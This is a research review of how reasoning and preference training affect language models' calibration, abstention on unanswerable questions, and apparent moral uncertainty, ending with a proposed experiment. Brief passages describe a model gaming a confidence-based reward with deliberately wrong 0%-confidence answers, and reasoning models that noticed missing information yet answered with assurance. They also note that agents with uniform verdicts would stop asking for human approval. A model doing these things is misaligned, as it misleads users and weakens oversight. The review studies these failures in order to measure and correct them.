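In the simplest form of reasoning training, a correct final answer earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns 0. If a model has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p on average and "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing therefore earns more on average than abstaining whenever p is above 0, even if p is only 0.01.

Penalizing wrong answers changes when a model should guess. If a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses k, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − k(1 − p) on average. This is above 0, the score for not answering, only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). With a penalty of 1, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a penalty of 3, only when it is more than 75% likely.

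Developers could also reward accurate statements of confidence. Suppose a model states a confidence c and loses the square of the difference between c and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its average loss is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The expected loss is lowest when the model's stated confidence equals its chance of being right, so a model with a 30% chance of being right does best by stating 30%. Developers would have to combine this loss with a reward for correct answers, because a model could otherwise avoid any loss by giving an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence.

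For questions without an answer key, a reward can use the share of people who agree in place of the outcome. *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (2026) describes a reward that is higher when a model's stated confidence is closer to the split in human labels. In the mother's case, this reward would favour "refuse, 60% sure" if 60% of people would refuse. It would also train the model to report public opinion as its own confidence, which is a mistake if the two should differ.

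None of this shows how reasoning training affects moral answers, because the training would make models reluctant to admit doubt about ethics only if that reluctance carried over from other problems.

### Stated confidence on factual questions

The best evidence on stated confidence, by contrast, favors reasoning models. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of factual and technical questions. Each model gave an answer and chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

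Higher accuracy doesn't fully explain why reasoning models are better calibrated. On one set of trivia questions, Qwen2.5 32B and a reasoning model built from the same base had similar accuracy (72% and 73%), but their calibration errors were 0.129 and 0.042. The ordinary model put more than 80% of its answers in the top two confidence levels. Reasoning models also became better calibrated as their reasoning went on, and calibration worsened when the researchers removed steps such as exploring alternatives and backtracking.

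One of the six comparisons is doubtful. The published scores for Qwen3 32B in thinking mode are identical to those for QwQ, a different model, on every measure, which suggests a copying error. The doubt matters because Qwen3 was the only model the team tested with the same weights in both modes. The other five comparisons don't depend on the Qwen3 scores.

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, seem to contradict this result. They took 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, hid the confidence level that scientists had attached to each, and asked models to guess it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash overestimated the scientists' confidence more when it was allowed to reason for longer.

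The models were predicting how sure other people were, though, not how likely their own answers were to be right. Comparing models also doesn't show that reasoning generally raises these estimates. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, overestimated people's certainty by an average of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.28 for GPT-4o, which doesn't reason.

In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) argue that longer reasoning can make a model more committed to a wrong first guess. They gave 47 trick questions to Llama 3.1 8B under four different instructions, ranging from answering directly to exploring several approaches. Their evidence is weak because only 42% of the responses in the whole study were usable, and a model that hedged instead of giving a number would have dropped out of the results.

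The reported calibration errors also can't be right. With no reasoning, the model's average confidence was 49 percentage points above its accuracy, but the reported calibration error was only 0.044. Calibration error is a weighted average of the gaps in each group, which can't be smaller than the overall gap, so it should have been at least 0.49.

By the overall gap between confidence and accuracy, however, reasoning made this model less overconfident. With the most reasoning, the gap fell to 24.5 points, because accuracy rose from 46% to 74% while average confidence rose only from 95% to 98%. The experiment included no ambiguous dilemmas, where the same small rise in confidence would be harder to justify because no one could point to a matching gain in accuracy.

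### Declining to answer

A model can also express doubt by not giving a definite answer. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include questions that have no known answer, rest on false assumptions or lack necessary information. They counted a reply as an abstention if it declined to answer, asked for clarification or clearly expressed uncertainty. A small Llama model classified the replies and agreed with human readers on 88% of a sample.

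Their main measure, *abstention recall*, is the share of questions on which a model abstained when it should have. These are averages over all the datasets:

| Comparison | Abstention recall |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B → 70B → 405B | 66% → 64% → 68% |
| Llama 3.3 70B → R1 Llama 70B | 66% → 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B → s1.1 32B | 71% → 43% |
| Tulu 3 8B, before → after preference training | 43% → 53% |
| Tulu 3 70B, before → after preference training | 57% → 67% |
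| Tulu 3 8B, before → after rewards for correct answers | 53% → 51% |
| Tulu 3 70B, before → after rewards for correct answers | 67% → 66% |

Recall barely changed with size among the Llama models, but it fell by 20 and 28 points in the two models that had learned to reason at length. Those models, s1.1 and R1 Llama, learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, so the drops are only indirect evidence for the argument about rewards. Tulu 3 is a more direct test because its developers published versions from before and after a stage that rewarded correct answers. That stage lowered recall by only 1 or 2 points, though a longer one might have a larger effect. R1 Llama could also have got its lower recall from imitating DeepSeek R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning.

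The two reasoning models often recognised a problem with a question and answered anyway. One question asked how fast the top of a sliding ladder was moving, without giving the ladder's length or any other speed. In its reasoning, s1.1 repeatedly noted that the length was missing, tried several lengths, and then chose one of the multiple-choice options. Kirichenko and colleagues found that uncertainty appeared more often in the written reasoning than in the final answers.

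These results are compatible with Yoon's, even though both studies included models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek R1. Yoon and colleagues asked models how confident they were on questions that had answers, whereas AbstentionBench tested whether models would express doubt unprompted on questions that often had none. A model that answered every question with 60% confidence and was right 60% of the time would be perfectly calibrated but have an abstention recall of zero. Reasoning could therefore make models better at reporting their confidence when asked but less likely to raise doubts unprompted.

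AbstentionBench includes moral questions from MoralChoice, one of its 20 datasets. Abstaining counts as correct on the ambiguous dilemmas and incorrect on the clear cases. But the averages in the table combine MoralChoice with the 19 other datasets, so a 20-point fall overall doesn't mean a 20-point fall on moral dilemmas.

Whether a model should abstain on every ambiguous dilemma is also debatable, since someone facing a decision may want a recommendation with an honest account of its weaknesses. A model might also abstain because its developer's guidance tells it to present balanced perspectives, or because it tends to avoid ethical questions in general, so higher recall on these dilemmas wouldn't necessarily mean that it was more aware of its own uncertainty.

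### Restoring abstention

Two later studies suggest that the loss of abstention is easy to reverse, at least for questions with missing information. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models of 4 to 32 billion parameters with their ordinary versions. Half of the test questions came from AbstentionBench, and half were school mathematics problems, some with a necessary number removed. The ordinary versions were better at abstaining on unanswerable questions than at answering the others, while the reasoning versions were worse at abstaining. When the reasoning models detected that something was missing, they did so within roughly the first quarter of their reasoning.

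The researchers then gave four small reasoning models more reinforcement learning, this time counting a correct abstention as a success. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable. One reward also penalised reasoning that continued after the model had noticed the missing information:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if correct, 0 if not) − 0.5 × (share of reasoning after that point)

Abstention improved in all four models, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 percentage points. Rewarding correctness without the penalty also improved abstention. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't have to discourage models from saying they are unsure. Its effect depends on which questions the training includes and whether it can reward the answer "I can't tell."

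Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, needed only one training question to teach a model when to abstain. The question asked for the cost of a phone call but left out the initial price per minute. They gave a frozen copy of the model a two-sentence instruction to answer if the question was answerable and abstain if it wasn't, then trained the model, without that instruction, to match the copy's token probabilities.

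After ten training steps, Qwen3 4B correctly abstained on 86% of unanswerable test questions, which included questions about history and graduate-level science, up from 47% before training. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 91% to 87%. Adding the instruction to the original model's prompt was enough to raise correct abstention to 75%. Training on a version of the phone question with the missing price restored did not help.

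The original model could evidently detect many of these gaps but usually answered anyway. Ten training steps can nearly double how often a model abstains, so the abstention rate is a poor guide to what the model can recognise. It is unknown whether the same is true of moral doubt, because Li and Gu tested no moral questions. The skill may not carry over to them, since a model can find a missing price by checking what a calculation needs, but a moral dilemma can remain hard even when the prompt contains every relevant fact.

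### Matching the split in moral judgments

Direct evidence about ethics comes mainly from comparing models' answers with human disagreement. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 everyday dilemmas, averaging 32 comments each, from the Reddit forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva also used. They had a model rewrite the posts to remove the forum's style and kept only those it could no longer identify as coming from the forum. They asked ten models whether the behaviour in each dilemma was acceptable, repeating the question as many times as there were human judgments.

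The study measured the gap between the share of people and the share of a model's answers that called the behaviour acceptable. If 50% of people and 90% of a model's answers called it acceptable, the gap would be 0.4. The best single models had an average gap of 0.25, and they included both GPT-4o mini, which has no reasoning training, and OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini. These results show no sign that reasoning training moved models closer to human disagreement or further from it, though the three models also differ in other ways.

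The models matched people well where people agreed. Where commenters were almost evenly split, the average gap for the GPT models rose to 0.34, and even the best models often settled on one verdict, usually "acceptable". With 32 answers on each side, noise alone would produce an average gap of about 0.10 even if a model had the same underlying 50–50 split as people. Noise therefore can't account for most of the 0.34, which means the GPT models' verdicts were more uniform than the commenters'.

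The overall average gap of 0.25 is less informative. A model that split 50–50 on every dilemma would have the same average if the dilemmas were spread evenly between 50% and 100% agreement, as the forum posts roughly were. Its gap would be near zero on the closest cases and largest on the clearest ones, the opposite of what the real models did.

The models' explanations also drew on a narrower range of values. Ten values, led by autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of the values they mentioned, while people's ten most common values made up 35.2% of theirs. When Russo and colleagues prompted models with different sets of values drawn from people's explanations, the match with human judgments improved by 64.3%. Prompting can therefore bring a model's spread of verdicts closer to people's without changing its weights. But the wider spread comes from having the model answer from many viewpoints in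 turn, which is more like simulating a crowd than like one adviser saying how unsure they are.

### Whether reasoning helps predict disagreement

A model that always gives the same verdict might still be able to report that people disagree. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, asked models what share of people would apply a given label to a text. The labels concerned hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot replies, so any conclusion about moral dilemmas is an extrapolation. They compared DeepSeek R1, and smaller models that imitate its reasoning, against ordinary models built on the same bases. The models ranged from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters.

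The researchers looked separately at texts where a third to a half of people disagreed with the majority. The table gives the average difference between the predicted and actual shares on these texts, calculated from the averages reported for the five labelling tasks.

| Type of model | No examples in the prompt | Five examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, answering directly | 0.26 | 0.24 |
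| Ordinary, reasoning step by step | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Reasoning model | 0.25 | 0.26 |

Ni and colleagues conclude that reasoning training makes predictions significantly worse when people disagree strongly, while step-by-step reasoning helps ordinary models. The averages support a weaker claim. Without examples, reasoning models did worse than ordinary models that reasoned step by step, but slightly better than ordinary models that answered directly.

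All these predictions were also worse than always guessing "half", which could never have been off by more than 0.17 because the actual shares lay between one third and two thirds. The test therefore favours any model that predicts disagreement on every text. On a random sample of texts, where people agreed more often, reasoning models' predictions were closer than ordinary models' in 62% of comparisons. Both results would follow if reasoning models simply made more extreme predictions.

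A reading of 40 examples suggests a possible explanation. In 85% of them, the reasoning models focused on the labelling instructions and assumed that everyone would apply them the same way, while the ordinary models considered people's different backgrounds. The researchers suspect that training on mathematics and programming encourages models to look for a single objective answer. A model with this tendency might also treat a moral dilemma as having one solution, but the study didn't test this.

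Larger models were somewhat better at predicting disagreement overall, though size helped more with predicting the majority's answer. The way the researchers asked mattered more than size or reasoning. On the most divided texts, asking a model directly what share of people would choose a label gave better predictions in 98% of comparisons than repeatedly asking for the most likely label and counting the answers. A model that calls an action acceptable every time, as some did in Russo's study, may therefore be able to predict that many people would object.

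Ni and colleagues also explain why good calibration doesn't guarantee good predictions of disagreement. Suppose 60% of people choose one label and researchers count the majority's choice as correct. A model that gives this label with 100% confidence is perfectly calibrated by that standard, but its answer doesn't show that 40% of people disagree.

### Training on divided judgments

Developers can train models on the split in people's answers. Senthilkumar, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2024) did this with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity*. One of their datasets contained pairs of actions, with human votes on which was less ethical. They used cross-entropy, the logarithmic penalty also used in pretraining, to measure how closely the models matched people's answers. Lower scores mean a closer match.

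Training lowered the cross-entropy on these pairs for all three models, from 0.73 to 0.70 for Zephyr, from 0.71 to 0.70 for Mistral and from 0.74 to 0.68 for Llama. But a model that always gave both actions a probability of one half would score 0.69, assuming the usual natural logarithms. After training, Zephyr and Mistral were still slightly worse than that, and Llama was only slightly better. Much of the improvement could have come from making the models less extreme on every question, without teaching them which questions divide people.

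## Whether firmer verdicts mean less moral uncertainty

In surveys, newer and larger models often give firmer moral verdicts than older, smaller ones. This doesn't by itself show that they are less uncertain about ethics, because a sensible agent with divided credences can still choose the same way every time.

### Firm choices from divided credences

MacAskill and colleagues defend a rule called maximising expected choiceworthiness. An action's choiceworthiness is a number for how strongly a moral theory supports it. To get the expected choiceworthiness of an action a, an agent multiplies its choiceworthiness under each theory t by the credence in that theory, then adds up the results:

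EC(a) = Σ credence(t) × choiceworthiness of a under t

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 in a theory that values action A at 10 and action B at 0, and a credence of 0.4 in a theory that values A at 0 and B at 8. Then

EC(A) = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

EC(B) = 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 8 = 3.2

The agent picks A every time, so its choices have 0 bits of entropy, even though its credences have 0.97 bits, nearly the maximum. It would choose A at any credence above 4/9 in the theory favouring A, so we can infer from its choices only that its credence is above that threshold.

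A simpler rule, My Favourite Theory, is to do whatever the most probable theory permits. It also selects A every time here. MacAskill and colleagues reject it because it ignores how much is at stake. If an action is permissible under a theory with a credence of 0.51 but gravely wrong under one with a credence of 0.49, the rule allows it even when the alternative is at worst slightly wrong.

The rule can also reverse a firm verdict merely because one theory is divided into two. In one of their examples, Sophie has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism, which permits killing one person to save ten, and 0.4 in a theory that forbids it. She then realises that she had been counting two slightly different versions of utilitarianism as one theory, and that her credence in each is 0.3. Her favourite theory is now the one that forbids killing, although her total credence in utilitarianism is still 0.6.

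Expected choiceworthiness is difficult to apply because a 10 on one theory's scale has to be comparable with an 8 on another's. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, recommend maximizing it only when that is possible. The example matters even if a language model calculates nothing like this, because any rule that turns credences into a single best choice will hide how divided they are.

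Another of MacAskill and colleagues' examples shows how much the available options can affect the entropy of someone's choices. Susan can give a drug to a human, give it to a chimpanzee or split it between them. She has a credence of 0.5 that chimpanzee welfare matters a great deal and 0.5 that it doesn't matter at all. Giving the whole drug to either one might be extremely wrong, while splitting it would be slightly wrong on both views. MacAskill and colleagues think she should split it, and if she follows this advice she will do so every time. If a forced-choice survey left out that option, the other two would be tied. If she then chose by tossing a coin, the entropy of her choices would rise from 0 bits to 1 with no change in her credences.

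A model can also split its answers evenly without being morally uncertain. Someone certain of a theory that values A and B equally might toss a coin between them. Noise can produce the same result, as it did when some small models in MoralChoice gave divided answers to easy questions. A model's split would match its credences if, for each answer, it picked a theory with probability equal to its credence in that theory, but Wasson and colleagues' results suggest that most split answers don't arise this way.

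### Four explanations and what they predict

A firmer verdict could have at least four explanations:

- **Less noise.** The model leans the same way as before, but chance and the order of the options affect its answers less.
- **A decision rule.** The model's credences are still divided, but it now picks the option they favour more reliably.
- **A trained style.** Preference training rewarded firm answers, or sharpened a slight lean, without changing what the model believes.
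- **Narrowed credences.** The model has become more confident in one moral theory, perhaps for good reasons, such as having learned better arguments.

These can occur together, but they make different predictions.

| Test | Less noise | Decision rule | Trained style | Narrowed credences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Fewer reversals, especially from reordering the options | Few reversals unless the options are nearly tied | Firm answers in every format, but not always the same answer | Few reversals in any format |
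| New arguments | Same average effect as before, with less scatter | No effect until an argument tips the balance, then a full reversal | Little relation between an argument's quality and its effect | Only strong arguments reverse the verdict |
| Raised stakes | Same average effect as before, with less scatter | Reversal at moderate stakes, if the rule weighs stakes | Little effect | Reversal only at very high stakes |
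| Requests for credences | Same average, with less scatter | Divided credences | High numbers even for hard cases, or whatever training rewarded | Numbers near 0 or 1 |
| Internal measurements | Same signals, with less variation | Clear signals for both sides | Signals for both sides that no longer show in the answer | Weaker signals for the rejected side |

Varying the stakes is especially useful because it can reveal a credence that can't be inferred from the verdict alone. In the worked example, suppose researchers gradually raise B's value under the theory that favours it. An agent that maximises expected choiceworthiness will switch to B when that value exceeds 10c/(1 − c), where c is the agent's credence in the theory favouring A.

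| Credence in the theory favouring A | Value of B at which the agent switches |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 15 |
| 0.8 | 40 |
| 0.95 | 190 |

All three agents give the same firm verdict when B is worth 8, but they switch at very different points. An agent that follows its favourite theory would never switch, so the test has to be combined with others, such as presenting new arguments. If an argument triples the odds of the theory favouring B, a credence of 0.6 in the other theory falls to 0.33 and the verdict reverses, while a credence of 0.95 falls only to 0.86 and the verdict stays the same.

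Researchers have run versions of these tests, though not to separate the four explanations. Narrowed credences alone don't easily explain the rewording results. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment, for example, just moving the instructions changed many of GPT-4.1's verdicts. Newer models may be more consistent. Madur gave five of them ten scenarios in two wordings each, and every model reached the same verdict on at least nine, with or without thinking. But with only ten pairs, the true rate of reversals could be much higher than observed.

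MINT's overview describes a 2024 experiment in which Yuan and colleagues gave 20 models 1,730 dilemmas where both options were defensible. The models strongly preferred some values to others, such as truth to loyalty, and kept these preferences even when the researchers specified bad consequences. Larger models were more resistant to such consequences. We would not expect this from models that had divided credences and followed a rule that weighs stakes. It would fit narrowed credences, except that the best models gave the same answer only 60% to 80% of the time when a dilemma was formulated differently. A trained style, or a rule that ignores stakes, fits both findings better.

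Kim and Flanigan's results on outside opinion also suggest that decisive verdicts do not always mean low moral uncertainty. Notes that endorsed a different answer without giving reasons often overturned even highly decisive moral answers. An agent could reasonably defer to experts, but if its credence were really above 0.9, unexplained endorsements should not change its mind so often.

### Whether models have credences

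Two of the four explanations assume that models have credences, which is disputed. Keeling and Street (2024) argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that scientists who attribute credences to models usually mean literally that the models have mental states like human credences. They think it plausible that models have such states but find the evidence inconclusive. They also argue that, even if the states exist, the usual ways of measuring them may not work.

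Researchers can ask a model how confident it is, but its reply is partly random, so a single report might not reflect its credence. They can repeat the question and count the answers, but the counts depend on the temperature and on whether the software excludes unlikely tokens. Keeling and Street suggest avoiding these distortions by using a temperature of 1 and excluding no tokens. Even then, they see no established reason for the spread of answers to match a credence.

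Reading the token probabilities directly raises another problem, because a token is a piece of text and a credence is about a claim. Suppose someone asks a model whether refusing the dying mother is right, and it gives a probability of 0.42 to "yes", 0.28 to "no" and 0.30 to "unsure". Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, would calculate its credence by dividing the probability of agreeing by the total probability of agreeing or disagreeing:

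0.42 / (0.42 + 0.28) = 0.6

Keeling and Street reject this kind of formula because "unsure" is also a genuine attitude to the claim, and there is no obvious way to combine it with the other two answers. Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave such expressions out of the definition so that they can ask whether a model's expressions of confidence match its credence. The choice matters for moral questions, where hedging is common. If training removed "unsure" and raised the probabilities of the other two answers to 0.6 and 0.4, the model would sound much more certain, but its credence on this definition would still be 0.6.

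Hofweber and colleagues also doubt that a purely pretrained model has beliefs. They argue that a belief is defective if it is false, whereas pretraining only requires a model's internal states to help predict text. Further training that rewards truthful answers could make truth a standard those states have to meet. They acknowledge the objection that human raters reward what they believe is true, rather than what is true. This objection is especially strong for ambiguous dilemmas, where raters disagree and there is no answer key to correct them. A model could therefore have beliefs about kidney disease but only learned responses about assisted dying.

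One approach is to test whether attributing a belief to a model helps predict what it will do. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested this on nine models with three kinds of factual question: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. The study asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases per topic. Some questions called for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to test the patient.

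They then tried to explain all 16 answers with a single number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. This worked well for the most capable models. Beliefs inferred from their stated probabilities predicted their decisions, and vice versa. In the best models, one stated probability was nearly as informative as all the other answers combined, which is a partial reply to Keeling and Street's worry about self-reports.

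Smolin and Wilder also found that capable models act more nearly as if they had a threshold, choosing one option whenever the belief is above it and the other whenever it is below. In their model of a yes-or-no decision, if the threshold is 0.5, the odds of choosing an option are

(z / (1 − z))^β

where z is the belief that favours it and β measures how sharply the choice depends on the belief. With z at 0.6, the model chooses the option 60% of the time if β is 1, 88% if β is 5 and 98% if β is 10. A model could thus become almost perfectly decisive while its belief stayed at 0.6. If moral verdicts work in the same way, greater capability would make them firmer without any loss of moral uncertainty.

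Smolin and Wilder's study had no moral questions, and this kind of coherence may not extend to them. In *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, Freedman and Toni (2025) used claims with no settled truth value and found that the models available at the time could not give rational and coherent probabilities for them. The models they tested were older than the best ones in Smolin and Wilder's study, so the difference in results could come from the models or from the questions.

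Even a successful prediction may not settle what a credence is. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein, who hold that attributing a belief requires accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, not just a single verbal report. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that models believe anything. *Deflating Deflationism* (Keeling, Grzankowski and colleagues, 2025) examines arguments meant to debunk claims about AI mental states in general.

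It is also unclear whether the credence would belong to the model or to a single conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several chains of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each chain. About half of the variation in the probabilities came from differences between chains. If moral verdicts vary in the same way, moral uncertainty might be a property of the model across runs rather than of any single conversation.

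### Looking for conflict inside a model

Measurements of a model's internal activity could in principle show that its credence is divided even when its answer is firm. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, trained probes, which are simple classifiers that make predictions from this activity, using questions about duties for one and questions about consequences for another. They then looked for scenarios on which the two probes made confident but conflicting predictions. Models gave more varied answers to these scenarios, with correlations of 0.36 for Mistral 7B, 0.29 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.32 for Llama 3.3 70B.

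Xu and colleagues suggest that heavy preference training may mask conflict without resolving it, partly because the correlation seemed weaker in the 70-billion-parameter model. But it was weaker still in Qwen2.5 7B, and all three estimates are imprecise. The researchers also found that the probes' predictions often changed when a scenario was paraphrased. Pushing the model's activity along the probes' directions changed whether it preferred option A or B but did not improve its ethical accuracy. The probes may have learned the style of the questions rather than anything about ethics.

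In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes on small base models from Ai2 to detect six moral concerns, such as care and authority, and dilemmas that set two of them against each other. A dilemma's direction in the model's internal space was partly a combination of the directions for its two concerns. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents moral tension rather than a judgment it has already made. However, the dilemma probes learned only to tell dilemmas from neutral sentences, so they would detect the tension whether or not the model had also settled on an answer.

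### Why lost hesitation could matter anyway

The strongest case that firmer verdicts are a problem holds whatever models believe, because people and software act on a model's answers and have no access to its credences. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, notes that models already serve as moral advisers and as agents that act in a person's place. If an adviser recommends A in the same assured tone whether its credence is 0.6 or 0.99, the user has no reason to get a second opinion when it is 0.6. An agent that asks for human approval only when its repeated answers disagree would stop asking once those answers became consistent.

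Uniform verdicts also concentrate risk. Suppose a model handles 1,000 similar cases, with a credence of 0.6 that verdict A is right in all of them and 0.4 that verdict B is. If it always chooses A, it makes either no mistakes or 1,000, with an average of 400. If it instead chooses A at random 60% of the time, it makes about 400 or 600 mistakes, with an average of 480. Splitting verdicts this way avoids getting every case wrong, but it is a poor substitute for hesitation because it leads to more mistakes on average and each person still hears only one verdict.

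Users are more likely to lose the behaviour that usually comes with uncertainty, such as admitting doubt, asking for missing facts or suggesting a compromise. Reasoning models' lower abstention rates are some evidence of this loss, although most of the questions in that comparison were not moral. Researchers have rarely measured this behaviour in moral cases. Of the 69 papers on models' moral competence that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, only three tested whether a model can tell when it needs more information.

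The cause still matters for anyone trying to restore the hesitation. If a model has only learned an assured style, a short instruction or a little training might be enough, as it was for mathematics problems with missing information. If its credences have narrowed, the same instruction would make it express more uncertainty than those credences reflect.

### Why comparing released models cannot settle the cause

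Larger models are usually newer and trained on more text with different methods. Statistical adjustments help separate the effect of size from these other differences only if some models break this pattern, such as large but old models or small but heavily trained ones. Sauter and Schirmer's sample had only a few of these, including the small but recent Qwen3 models.

Madur's scenarios draw on philosophers such as Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose trolley cases appear in many books and web pages, often with a standard verdict. A larger model may also have memorized that verdict better, which would make it firmer on the trolley problem without affecting its answers to unfamiliar cases. Snoswell and colleagues found that 66 of the 69 papers used fixed sets of questions, which may have been in newer models' training data.

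According to MINT, Kilov and colleagues found in 2025 that models generally did better than non-expert people at analysing standard moral vignettes, but that several did significantly worse when new scenarios mixed the relevant facts in with irrelevant ones. The new scenarios were unfamiliar and also harder to read, so memory of the standard vignettes is only one possible explanation for the difference.

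Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than agreement between independent judges. If five independent judges each had a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, the odds that a unanimous verdict was right would be 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1. If all five had copied one source, the odds would be only 1.5 to 1. Language models fall between these two cases, because they learn from overlapping text and developers sometimes train one model on another's output. When several models give the same firm verdict, they may have learned it from the same source.

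None of these comparisons include the newest models. Madur's study covered models released up to April 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Tennant and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Smolin and Wilder's factual study included two versions of GPT-5.6. Newer models include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4, and the trends in older models may not have continued in them.

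### An experiment that could separate the causes

A better experiment would train new models that differ in one respect at a time. Researchers could pretrain models of three sizes on the same text, then give each the same brief instruction tuning so that all could answer in the same format. The OLMo models would be a practical starting point because Ai2 has published intermediate versions of them.

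The researchers would then make six versions of each model. Two would have no preference training, two would learn from ratings that favour firm answers, and two would learn from ratings that treat firm and hedged answers equally. One version in each pair would also have reasoning training on mathematics and programming. That makes 18 models, or 54 if the researchers run everything three times to allow for chance differences in training.

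People would have to write the dilemmas after the models' training text was collected. The dilemmas should include clear cases, ambiguous ones and deliberate ties. Each model would answer every dilemma about a hundred times in each of several wordings, at a temperature of 1, both directly and after reasoning. The researchers would then raise the stakes step by step and add arguments of similar length but different quality.

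Smolin and Wilder's method could help to interpret the results because it infers a model's belief from its answers without requiring the right answer to be known. The researchers could ask the model how likely it is that refusing the mother is right, and separately tell it to refuse only if it is at least 60%, 80% or 95% sure. If larger models were more certain, their inferred beliefs would move towards 0 or 1. If they were applying a decision rule, their beliefs would stay between those extremes, but their choices would switch more sharply at the instructed threshold. A sharper switch could also come from less noise, so it would be important to check whether the smaller models already followed the thresholds on average.

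If firmness were a trained style, the versions trained on the two kinds of ratings would differ. Style would be the best explanation if only the models rewarded for firm answers became more decisive and their inferred beliefs didn't change. Comparing the two versions in each pair would show the effect of reasoning training on both direct and reasoned answers. Researchers could then use probes to look for the rejected side of each dilemma, provided that the readings held up when the wording changed and that changing the measured activity also changed the verdict.

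An academic group could probably afford this only with models of a few billion parameters, and the results might not hold for much larger ones. The companies that build the largest models could run the same tests on the intermediate versions they already have.
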